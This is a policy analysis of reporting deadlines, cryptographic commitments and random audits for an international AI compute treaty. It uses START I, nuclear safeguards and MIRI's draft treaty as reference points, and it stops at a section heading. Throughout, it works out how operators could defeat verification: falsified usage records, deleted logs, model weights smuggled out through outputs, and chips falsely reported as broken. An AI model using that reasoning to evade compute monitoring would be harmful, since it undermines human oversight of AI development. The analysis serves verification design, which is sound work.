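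## How long to delay a report, and what delay conceals

Negotiators who want slow reports usually argue that data become less useful to rivals as they age. How much less depends on the item. The address of a data centre is as useful to a rival after a year as on the first day, whereas news that a training run has begun may be worthless once the finished model is on sale. A drafter therefore has to ask how fast each item loses its value to a rival and how fast to an inspector.

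### How fast a chip total goes out of date

If a country's computing capacity doubles every d months, its capacity today is 2^(m/d) times the figure from m months ago. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With d = 9, a figure three months old must be multiplied by 1.26 to give today's capacity, a figure six months old by 1.59, and a figure a year old by 2.52. With quarterly reports and a three-month reporting lag, the latest figure is three months old when it is reported and six months old by the time the next one arrives, so the factor rises from 1.26 to 1.59 between reports.

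The nine-month doubling describes sales, but a holdings report describes the stock. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow at the same rate. But sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so the stock of older chips was small compared with new sales, and for a while the stock grew faster than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, a doubling every 7.6 months. By mid-2026 the two rates were nearly equal. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold, a doubling every 8.7 months. Nine months is therefore a fair approximation for the stock at the end of 2026, though it would have been too slow a year earlier.

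| Age of the figure | Factor if capacity triples each year | Factor if it doubles every 9 months | Factor if it doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| 6 months | 1.73 | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| 12 months | 3.00 | 2.52 | 1.41 |

Real sales figures fit the formula quite well. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from 16 million three months earlier and 12 million six months earlier. The total at the end of 2025 was therefore 1.25 times the three-month-old figure and 1.67 times the six-month-old one.

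The formula holds only while growth stays exponential. A country that has 10 million H100-equivalents and adds a constant 2 million a quarter will have 18 million after a year, an increase by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.52. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Its totals do not explicitly account for retired chips, but it thinks this matters little because most chips in the stock are new.

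A country's computing capacity may also grow at a different rate from the world's. *The Epoch Brief* reports that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In a country with few chips, a single new data centre could double the national total in a month.

### What a rival can work out anyway

If a rival knows roughly how fast a country's compute stock is growing, delaying a report by a year conceals only how far the stock has departed from that trend. When the stock doubles every nine months, a year-old figure misses 60 percent of the present total, but the rival can estimate that total by multiplying the old figure by about 2.5.

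Suppose a government declares one million H100-equivalents, and a rival believes the country's capacity is growing by a factor of 2 to 3.3 a year. The upper figure is Epoch AI's estimate of average growth since 2022.

| Age of the figure | Share of the present stock it misses, at a 9-month doubling | Rival's estimate of the present stock | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 1.06–1.10 million | ±2% |
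| 3 months | 21% | 1.19–1.35 million | ±6% |
| 6 months | 37% | 1.41–1.82 million | ±13% |
| 12 months | 60% | 2.0–3.3 million | ±25% |

The last column is the better measure of what a delay protects, and for lags of up to three months it protects very little.

Shipments sometimes depart far from the trend. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. A rival who assumed 2.5-fold annual growth would have expected a rise of about 26 percent, from 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.26 million, but Broadcom shipped about 2 million. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest, so a rival who had learned the number of chips but not their type would still have guessed too low.

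However, *The Epoch Brief* reported that surge on 11 November, about three and a half months after the fiscal quarter ended. A government that withheld such a figure for six months would not have kept it from rivals who read public research.

Outsiders know much less about some suppliers than about others. Epoch AI estimates 681,000 units for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the first quarter of 2024, it estimates 12,500, with a range of 6,250 to 25,000, and the data includes a note that the Huawei ranges should not be taken too literally. A prompt declaration would therefore reveal more about a country that relies on Huawei than about one that buys from Nvidia. Under identical deadlines, China would give up more than the United States, and its negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

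Inspectors also look for departures from the trend, because these may point to unreported imports or diverted chips. A delay that conceals these departures from a rival also conceals them from any inspector who reads the data on the same day as the rival.

Delay can also hurt the government that asks for it. Suppose its capacity stopped growing a year ago at one million H100-equivalents. A rival that has only year-old data and expects capacity to double every nine months will assume 2.5 million, and may buy more chips in response to a build-up that isn't happening. A prompt report would have reassured the rival. A government that is falling behind may still want the delay because it makes the government look stronger than it is.

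### Locations and runs in progress

A data centre stays in the same place for years, so an old report of its location is usually still accurate. Delaying the address by three months hides it only for the first three months, and after that the recipient has it for good. The important decision is whether a given recipient should ever see the address.

Delaying reports on the largest sites would conceal little, because Epoch AI already publishes their names and dates their growth to the day. According to its data, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest on 11 August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 1 overtook it on 2 September. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 systems worldwide from public information. Smaller sites and government sites are harder for outsiders to find, and their owners have more to lose from declaring them.

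News of a training run in progress loses its value quickly. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days and tests it for another 60 before release. A rival who hears of the run on the first day can speed up its own programme, try to recruit the staff or try to steal the partly trained weights. Most of that advantage is gone once the model is on sale and everyone knows it exists, so a lag of 150 days would protect nearly everything the developer cares about. But an inspector who wants to stop a prohibited run needs the news well before day 90. The rival and the inspector both want the information early enough to act on it, so no single lag can satisfy the developer and still be useful for verification.

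A long series of old reports can reveal more than any one of them. A rival would learn almost nothing today from the date of one run two years ago. A rival with the dates and sizes of twenty runs would learn how often a developer trains, how much compute the developer uses on failed experiments, and perhaps when to expect the next model. Delay doesn't hide these patterns, because they change slowly. Reporting usage in wide size bands, or as a quarterly total, would hide more of them.

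### What START I kept from the public

START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, is a useful precedent because its parties agreed in detail on what each could publish, and when. They told each other about changes promptly, through communication centres that had to acknowledge each message within an hour, but the public had to wait. The State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* reproduces the annex that sets out the publication rules, which the parties agreed in May 1994. The annex sorts 153 kinds of notification into three groups.

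| Rule | Kinds of notification | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publishable three months after the activity ends | 100 | Six-monthly data updates, new facilities, construction of silos, conversions and eliminations, most inspection arrangements |
| Publishable after three months, unless the party that sent the notification asks for longer | 29 | Movements of mobile launchers, dispersals, major bomber exercises, transfers to other countries |
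| Never publishable | 24 | Accidental loss of a weapon, identifiers of individual mobile missiles, missile flight tests, messages about the joint commission's meetings |

Whatever the group, neither party could publish geographic coordinates, individuals' names or passport numbers, or the other party's messages in their original wording. The annex exempted officials who needed the information to carry out the treaty.

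The three months ran from the end of the activity, not from the date of the message. If a party gave 30 days' notice of a conversion that took 60 days, the public could read about it roughly six months after the other government did. A compute treaty that counted from the end of an activity would keep a run out of public view until after it finished, however long it took. A fixed lag of 90 days from notice would reveal a nine-month run with two thirds of it remaining.

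The items chosen for longer secrecy include movements of mobile launchers. A report of one movement is soon out of date, because a launcher that moved in March is probably somewhere else by July. But a collection of movements shows where launchers tend to go and how a force disperses in a crisis. This may be why the parties wanted the option of a longer delay, though the annex gives no reasons. The 29 kinds also include notice of a new kind of strategic weapon, which would stay sensitive for years.

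Each side gave the other the coordinates of its sites, though the coordinates could never be published. The ban on publication protected the sites from third countries, terrorists and the public, but not from the rival government, which had thousands of warheads to aim at them. Both governments evidently thought that their rival already knew where most of the sites were, or that verification was worth the risk.

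The parties could also share information with each other and permanently withhold it from the public. Under the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, only the government that had supplied recordings of a missile test could publish them, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

Publication depended on each government's attitude as well as the rules. Under START I, the two governments released overall totals twice a year, Kristensen recalls in *New START Data Exchange*, an article on the first exchange under the successor treaty. The detailed database was unclassified, but nobody published it routinely, reportedly because Russia objected. The United States would send a copy to anyone who asked. When New START began, an American official told Kristensen that "All exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release". Kristensen objected that the rest of the world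 might know less than before, which could create mistrust and make it harder to bring other nuclear states into later treaties. The United States later published overall totals under New START. A compute treaty meant to expand from two or three countries would face the same problem if its members kept everything secret.

### Reporting delays outside arms control

Governments and investors have worked with fixed reporting delays in several other fields. Their experience is only suggestive for compute, but some of them had strong reasons to hide their holdings.

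In 1997, nine governments agreed on guidelines (circulated by the IAEA as INFCIRC/549) for publishing how much civil plutonium they held at the end of each year. Yearly figures are enough when a stock changes slowly, and for most of the nine they were. China reported 40.9 kg for the end of 2016 and then stopped reporting. In 2017 it began building a fast reactor of a kind that can produce plutonium, so the figures ended just as other governments had a new reason to want them. Because the guidelines were voluntary, no one could declare China in breach. If a treaty had slow reports and no penalty for missing one, a party could leave in the same way, and the others might need a year or more to be sure that it had left.

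American investment managers with more than $100 million in certain securities must disclose their holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so the newest public data are between about 45 and 137 days old. Managers can ask the regulator for permission to keep some holdings confidential for longer. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang, Tang and Yang, 2013) found that these delayed holdings performed unusually well for up to twelve months. A 45-day delay was therefore too short to use up the advantage of the most sensitive positions, and managers apparently knew which positions those were.

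Slowly changing portfolios remain worth copying even after a much longer delay. In *Copycat Funds*, Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004) simulated investors who bought whatever certain expensive mutual funds had last disclosed, when the funds reported every six months. After expenses, the imitators did about as well as the originals. A list of compute sites and chip types also changes slowly, so most of it will still be accurate half a year later.

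An exemption like the one for 13F filings would let a treaty set a short deadline for nearly everything while keeping a few items confidential for longer. But a government planning a violation would ask for an exemption for the cluster involved, so an exemption should delay only what other governments and the public see, never what the inspectorate sees.

Central banks buy and sell currencies to influence exchange rates, and they prefer traders not to know while they are doing it. Their trading partners want to know afterwards, in case a country is holding its currency down to help its exporters. The trade agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018 requires each government to publish its interventions within seven days of the end of each month. South Korea, which had previously published nothing, announced in 2018 that it would start with six-monthly figures, released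 within three months, and move to quarterly ones after a year. Japan publishes a total each month and the daily amounts once a quarter. All three arrangements let an operation finish before it is disclosed. That is acceptable for currency intervention because an unfair exchange rate does its damage over months or years and governments can still respond, but a prohibited training run may have done its harm by the time it finishes.

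South Korea's gradual start might suit governments that have never declared their chips. Japan's practice of giving the total first and the detail later would also be easy for other states to adopt, since a national total reveals less than a list of sites.

### Whether holdings are less sensitive than usage

Many people who work on verification think that declaring who owns which chips reveals less than declaring what the chips do. The RAND-led working paper by Baker and colleagues supports this view. It defines confidentiality as keeping sensitive information from unauthorised access and singles out models, data and code, none of which appear in a list of chips. A usage report might show when a developer began a new model, how large the model was and how much computation the developer used for experiments. The detailed records behind the report could also expose code and data.

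Outsiders can likewise estimate how much compute companies have far better than what they do with it. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI calculates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but Epoch AI can only guess how the rest is divided between Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and services such as recommendations.

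Chips can also change users without changing a state's reported holdings. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. The chips, the address and the owner stayed the same, so a holdings report would not have shown the change. That deal became public, but a government might badly want to conceal that its armed forces were renting a commercial data centre.

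Military planners, however, might consider the location and capacity of data centres more sensitive than what the chips inside them are computing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Such an adversary could use a list of sites ranked by capacity to choose which few buildings to attack or sabotage first, and knowing what the chips were computing last quarter would add little.

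START I, whose parties exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites, is only a partly reassuring precedent for declaring where data centres are. Silos are built to survive attack, and submarines at sea have no fixed location to declare. A data centre is a large, fragile building that depends on power lines and cooling equipment. But the biggest ones are already on public maps, so declaring locations adds danger mainly for sites that outsiders haven't found.

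Delay is a poor answer to the targeting problem because the building will still be there when the report arrives. Parties worried about targeting would do better to restrict who receives the exact address. The inspectorate needs the address to visit, but other governments could perhaps manage with the region and a rough capacity, unless the inspectorate reported a problem at the site.

### What delay costs the inspector

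The case for delay looks weakest when all recipients get the data on the same day, because a delay that keeps the data from rivals keeps it from verifiers for just as long. Suppose negotiators propose to raise the lag on holdings reports from 30 days to 90. By the earlier estimate, about 119 days pass between the diversion of 10,000 chips and the end of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on them. The longer lag would use up another 60 of those days, about half the warning time. In exchange, a rival's margin of error on the national total would grow from about 2 percent to about 6. A government that takes the treaty seriously seems to have little reason to accept that trade.

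Delay does even more harm to usage reports. In the 29-day example, the time budget left only 8 days for the reporting interval, so one more week of lag would make periodic reports nearly useless for stopping the run.

A longer common lag makes more sense for information that inspectors don't need quickly. Annual research spending plans, or the number of staff at a site, might help an inspector understand a country's programme without ever triggering an urgent visit. The parties could report such items months late with little harm to verification.

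Giving the inspectorate a shorter lag than other governments avoids most of the conflict, but governments have to respond to any alarm the inspectorate raises, and they may be unwilling to confront a nuclear-armed state over data they are not yet allowed to read. The treaty could let the other parties read the data on a particular site as soon as the inspectorate opened a formal inquiry there. A government might then press for inquiries to see its rival's data early, so the inspectorate's staff would have to decide when to open one, under published criteria.

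The protection also lasts only as long as the inspectorate keeps the data secret. Its staff will include citizens of the rival states, and a single leak can give a rival the data as early as the inspectorate gets them. Leaking a national total would do little harm, as the margins of error show, but leaking details of a run in progress could be serious. That is a reason to send the inspectorate only what it needs to recognise a violation. If even that is too sensitive, a party could hand over a commitment to the record now and the record itself later.

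When two governments report directly to each other, as the United States and Russia did, the verifier is also the rival, so they can delay only publication. START I delayed it by three months, which barely weakened verification because the other party already had the data. But the delay also postponed any help from independent analysts. An analyst with sales estimates might notice that a country's declared total was a million chips too low, and might say so when a friendly government would rather not. Publishing national totals early and site details late would let analysts make that comparison while giving a foreign competitor little beyond what it could already extrapolate.

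## Recording data now and disclosing it later

A long reporting lag keeps data from rivals, but it also gives a government time to adjust its account to fit what inspectors have found. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without shortening the lag. On the day the government writes a record, it deposits a short code computed from the record. It keeps the record secret and hands it over months later, when anyone who holds the code can check that the record hasn't changed.

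### How a hash commitment works

The code comes from a hash function, a public algorithm that turns a message of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same message always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Working back from a hash to the message is infeasible, and so is finding two messages with the same hash. To commit to a day's usage at one site, an operator would take these steps:

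1. Write the record in an agreed format, giving the site, the date, the number of chips used for each purpose and the total operations performed.
2. Add a long random value, newly generated for that record, and keep it secret.
3. Compute the hash of the record and the random value together.
4. Sign the hash with a digital signature, which only the operator can produce, and deposit it with the inspectorate, which notes the time.
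5. On the disclosure date, or when an inspector asks, open the commitment by handing over the record and the random value. The inspectorate computes the hash again and compares it with the one it received.

Without the random value, a rival could guess the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker's specialised chip can compute 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware. A rival who knew that a site had fewer than a million chips could hash every possible count in a few billionths of a second and see which one matched. Guessing a record with three such numbers would take less than an hour and a half. A random value of 256 bits multiplies the number of guesses by about 10⁷⁷, which is more than any computer could try. The operator must not reuse the value, because opening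 one record would reveal it and let the rival guess the others.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) add a second random number, which the inspectors supply. This number shows that the state computed the hash after receiving it, though the state could have drafted the content earlier.

A dishonest operator might look for two records with the same hash, one true and one false, and later disclose whichever suited it. Finding such a pair with a 256-bit hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some 54 billion years on a million of those specialised chips. A flaw in the hash function could make the search much easier. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash using SHA-1, an older function, though cryptographers had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side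 propose a function it trusts and that the parties combine them, so that the combination is secure if either function is.

After opening a record, the state can prove that it had written that exact record by the deposit date. The signature lets the inspectorate prove to other governments that the state made the statement. Neither can use the hash to prove that the record is true. The treaty should allow only one deposit per site per day, or an operator could deposit two versions and choose between them later. Philippe and colleagues propose that each signature also cover the previous deposit, which would bind the state to its whole history of deposits.

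A government with 100 sites will not want to disclose all their records to answer a question about one. It can use a *Merkle tree* instead. It hashes each record together with its own random value, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. That top hash commits the government to all 100 records. To disclose one site's record, the government gives the inspectorate the record, its random value and the seven other hashes needed to recompute the top hash. Because each record has its own random value, those seven hashes reveal nothing about the other sites.

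### An example with a 90-day lag

Suppose other governments may read each day's usage record after 90 days. Every day, the operator deposits a hash of that day's record. Every 30 days, the inspectors pick a few of the previous 30 days at random, and the operator has 24 hours to open the records for those days to the inspectorate alone. The table shows the chance that the inspectors open at least one false record.

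| False records among the 30 | 3 days opened | 6 days opened | 10 days opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 28% | 50% | 72% |
| 12 | 80% | 97% | 99.9% |

Three days of false records would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Hiding the same run on 10,000 chips would take twelve days of false records by the cautious estimate. Inspectors also have to recognise a false record when they check it. If they have an even chance of doing so each time, the 80 percent in the table falls to 49 percent.

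The operator could instead commit to a separate record for every job or chip, which would produce a very large number of records. Opening k of them at random would catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of records that are false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that opening 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

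The draw must depend on a random number that nobody knows until after the deposit. An operator who could predict the chosen days would write honest records for those days and false ones for the rest. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) suggest using the hash of the next block in a blockchain in *SciCheck*, a system for checking how scientists trained their models. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) similarly proposes using publicly available random numbers to choose which missile silos a state will show to be empty. The inspectorate and the state could also each commit to a number, then reveal both and combine them, so that neither controls the result. Inspectors would still want a small quota of days to choose themselves, in case a whistleblower or a satellite image points to a particular date.

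Monthly draws would come too late to stop most of these runs. Inspectors could instead give each record a one-in-ten chance of being drawn as soon as the operator deposits its hash, which would still average three openings a month. They would then read records only a day or two old. But if they sampled only new records, an operator whose record escaped the draw would know that nobody would read it for 90 days, and could use that time to destroy the supporting logs. Inspectors should therefore keep older records in the draw until disclosure.

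Random opening protects the details of particular days much better than it protects facts that stay true for weeks. Even if a state discloses only three days a month, a lawful training run lasting 60 days would show up in the sample every month. Philippe and colleagues' scheme partly addresses this, because each record has an outer level with basic facts and an inner level that the state can open later. A usage record could give total operations in the outer level, and customers' names and the size of each run in the inner one. Inspectors would ask for the inner level only if the totals looked wrong.

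### Mailbox declarations at nuclear plants

Since about the 1980s, nuclear inspectors have used declarations that plant operators record early and cannot change later. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the method. Each day, a plant's operator enters its receipts, production and shipments in a "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer. The operator also agrees to keep each item on site for a set number of days. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and compare the entries with the items in the plant.

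The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls such a visit a *short notice random inspection* and lists it as part of the safeguards approach for plants that make reactor fuel. Routine inspections of low-enriched uranium normally come with a week's notice, which gives an operator time to adjust its records. With a mailbox, the operator has already filed its entries by the time the notice arrives.

Boyer and colleagues calculated how long an enrichment plant operator would have to hold each cylinder of uranium to give inspectors about a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion.

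| Random inspections a year | Holding time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days |
| 10 | 20 days |
| 14 | 14 days |
| 18 | 11 days |

Multiplying the two columns gives nearly the same figure in every row, between 192 and 200 days, because the result depends mainly on whether a falsified cylinder is still there when inspectors arrive. Boyer and colleagues preferred 10 to 14 inspections because operators dislike long holding times and the IAEA dislikes extra trips.

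A data centre operator would store data instead of cylinders, which is much cheaper. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing everything a 100,000-chip data centre sends to its users in a year would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. A treaty could therefore require operators to keep their records for a year or more, so that inspectors could check the records from any given day even with only a few inspections. Checkpoints of partly trained models take up more space. To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer delete whatever the verifier hasn't selected, but inspectors then can't check it later.

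Mailboxes work less well against activity that leaves nothing behind. Boyer and colleagues considered an operator who had understated a plant's capacity by 20 percent and used the hidden capacity to make undeclared low-enriched uranium. Making a significant quantity would take 19 days, and inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for a 50 percent chance of arriving during that time. By the same reasoning, at least one of 13 random visits a year to a data centre would have a 66 percent chance of falling during a 29-day run, but only a 10 percent chance for a three-day run.

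A mailbox contains the declarations themselves, so the operator has to trust the inspectors not to misuse them. With a hash, the operator keeps the data until opening, but the inspectors depend on the operator to produce the record when they ask for it.

### The escrow scheme for nuclear sites

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed their scheme for declarations of holdings. It builds on Glaser and Philippe's *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Their main example is North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites early in the talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

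The scheme also makes it risky to leave a site off the list. It divides North Korea into 151,200 squares, each about a mile across, and gives each square an entry in a Merkle tree. Each entry is a commitment either to a description of a site or to nothing, so outsiders can't tell how many sites there are. If the United States suspects a location, it names the square and North Korea opens only that entry. If the entry describes a site, the two sides plan a later inspection. If it is empty, North Korea must accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

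A government that doesn't want to hand over a map of its data centres could use the same method. A grid this fine over China would have about eight million squares, which an ordinary computer could hash in minutes. The treaty would have to limit the number of challenges, because a rival with good satellite images could otherwise confirm the location of every large data centre. Random challenges would reveal little. Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to declare 100 to 200 sites, so fewer than one in 700 random challenges would find a site. They also assumed a freeze in which weapons stay where they are, but chips move, so a government would need to deposit a new tree on every reference date.

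*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state show that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. A party to a compute treaty might use such a proof to show that its committed chip counts add up to less than a cap, though the proof would be worthless if the counts were false.

### Logs from the chips themselves

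An operator can commit to a false daily record as easily as to a true one, so inspectors need evidence from a source other than the operator. Shavit proposes getting it from the chips, which would take snapshots of model weights. Each chip would hash its snapshot and either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. If it used a server, the chip would stop working until the server acknowledged the message, so the operator couldn't block the message and carry on training.

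Suppose an operator has committed to a record stating that every chip at a site spent 4 March answering users' questions with a particular model. The inspectors draw 4 March as the day to check, pick a chip that saved a snapshot that day, and ask for the weights that produced the snapshot's hash. The weights will match the declared model if the chip was running it, but no declared model will match the hash if the chip was training a new one.

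These hashes need a random value, even though nobody could guess the weights of an unknown model. Without it, a chip that ran a single finished model for weeks could produce the same hash repeatedly, and anyone with a copy of a public model could recognise its hash.

For declared training runs, Shavit suggests that chips log a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when the operator can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could later re-run parts of the training in a trusted cluster without seeing the model or data.

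The records also need a clear rule for counting operations. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that an operator describes as 10²⁵ FLOP may actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the record leaves out the repeated work, an operator could hide a second run half as large as the declared one by claiming that its operations were repeated calculations.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

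Nguyen and colleagues tested parts of such a system on small models. They had the trainer commit to checkpoints and then re-ran randomly chosen segments. Training statistics alone were not enough to distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics, but re-running segments caught the fabrications at roughly the rate the sampling formula predicts. If a fifth of the segments are fabricated, for example, ten checks have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one.

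The models in these tests had at most 500,000 parameters, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained a second model for comparison. An inspectorate couldn't do that for a frontier run, so it would have to rely on the re-run segments and find another way to decide how closely they must match. Researchers have also fooled earlier versions of this test with forged logs.

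Two other projects use similar tools. In *OVIG* (2026), a Merkle tree prevents a trainer from replacing checkpoints after seeing which ones the verifier has chosen. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records hashes and signatures during training, so far for simple models that handle images and tables.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device outside the chips that would hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and send only the hashes to inspectors. The operator would store the traffic and reproduce it on request in a separate cluster. Here too, an inspector might be able to guess the data behind a hash. Chatbots often send replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so an inspector could look up the hash of each one if the message contained nothing else unpredictable. Cankaya and colleagues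 recommend putting about ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together. They have not yet built the device, but expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even with the device, an operator could hide data in a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

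Trustworthy logs from the chips are further off. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way to monitor usage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari judges that schemes like Shavit's are plausible but lack working prototypes, and that physical inspection is ready now. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to start with hashes of operators' ordinary records, which need no new chips, and rely on inspections and interviews to check those records.

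### Refusals and runs that finish first

Cryptography cannot force a government to open a record. The government may refuse, or claim to have lost the random value, without which no one can match the record to its hash. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The other parties would still not know what the government was hiding.

Commitments partly resolve the conflict between speed and secrecy, because they prevent a government from rewriting its records before disclosing them. A government can commit to its account within a day, while its rivals wait 90 days to read it. If the parties only want to prove a violation afterwards, the long lag does little harm, because inspectors who find other evidence can ask for the relevant day's record and the government can't alter it.

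Stopping a run still requires someone to read the data while the chips are working. Suppose a run lasts 29 days, depositing and opening a record take a day each, and checking and response take a week each. To stop the run before it ends, inspectors have to open a record from one of the first 13 days. If they open each new record with a one-in-ten probability, they have a 75 percent chance of opening at least one in time, assuming they recognise the false record at once. Opening one in five raises the chance to 95 percent, but doubles the number of records that the inspectorate reads early and might leak. As with daily reports, even opening every record would be too slow to stop a three-day run.

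## Drafting a reporting schedule for compute

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a complete treaty text with reporting deadlines for compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set up an international inspectorate to enforce the ban. The drafters call many of their numbers best guesses and expect experts to revise them. They also suggest that a real treaty might leave such details to separate agreements, as nuclear safeguards do.

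### The time limits in MIRI's draft

| Subject | Time limit |
|---|---|
| First register of chip clusters | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Updated register | At least every 90 days |
| Transfer of AI chips | 14 days' notice |
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start; 30 days' silence counts as approval |
| Another party's concern | Acknowledge within 36 hours, clarify within 5 days |
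| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours |
| Review conference | Every three years |

The register covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and lists the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available. The draft requires each update to be accurate but doesn't specify the date the data must describe. The data would never be more than 90 days old if they described the day of submission, but they could be 120 days old if a government could take 30 days to compile them. Adding a sentence that sets the date would resolve the ambiguity.

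The transfer rule keeps the register current between updates. It applies to moves within a country as well as exports, and no transfer may go ahead until the inspectorate has had the chance to watch it. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction. Otherwise, the owner of 100,000 chips could report 5 percent of them as broken in a year and keep using them. Those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

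The 30-day rule for training runs gives developers only weak protection against an inspectorate that never answers. The inspectorate can extend the period as often as it likes by saying it needs more time, and the developer's government can then only appeal. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about three days on 1,000 H100-equivalents, so its developer might also wait ten times as long for permission as for the result. MIRI can accept this because it wants little new training. A treaty that allowed much larger runs would need a shorter wait and a limit on extensions.

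### What can happen in 90 days

At 40 percent utilisation, about 325 H100-equivalents can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Under the cautious assumptions used earlier (8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation), 130 are enough. A violator with a cluster of that size could start just after one update and finish before the next. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 could complete 30 such runs in 90 days, and 41 before the first register was due.

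The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, and the register is even less effective at enforcing this limit. Scher and colleagues, whose November 2025 paper contains a later version of the draft, calculate that 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, they would reach 10²³ in 73 days. A cluster of exactly 16 is too small for the register, so its owner could break the limit within a quarter without ever having to report the chips.

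A list of chips looks the same before and after a prohibited run, so more frequent updates would not reveal one at a declared site. The draft therefore also requires continuous on-site verification of how much the chips at declared sites are used. The inspectorate could post inspectors there, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run declared work at its own facility. A permanent presence has precedents. According to Scher and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

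If the inspectorate can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. The operator therefore bears the consequences of missing evidence. If the treaty relied on reports alone, an operator with incomplete logs could keep its chips running while inspectors argued about the logs.

The deadlines for disputes are short by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose five because AI develops quickly, and add that even five may be too long. If a party waits five days for an answer and one more for access to the site, 4,900 H100-equivalents can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in those six days, even if the vote to approve the inspection takes no time. A party can skip the clarification and request an inspection at once, but the operator still has up to 24 hours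 before inspectors enter. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, which makes it hard to carry chips away but doesn't prevent anyone inside from deleting logs.

### What the later version changes

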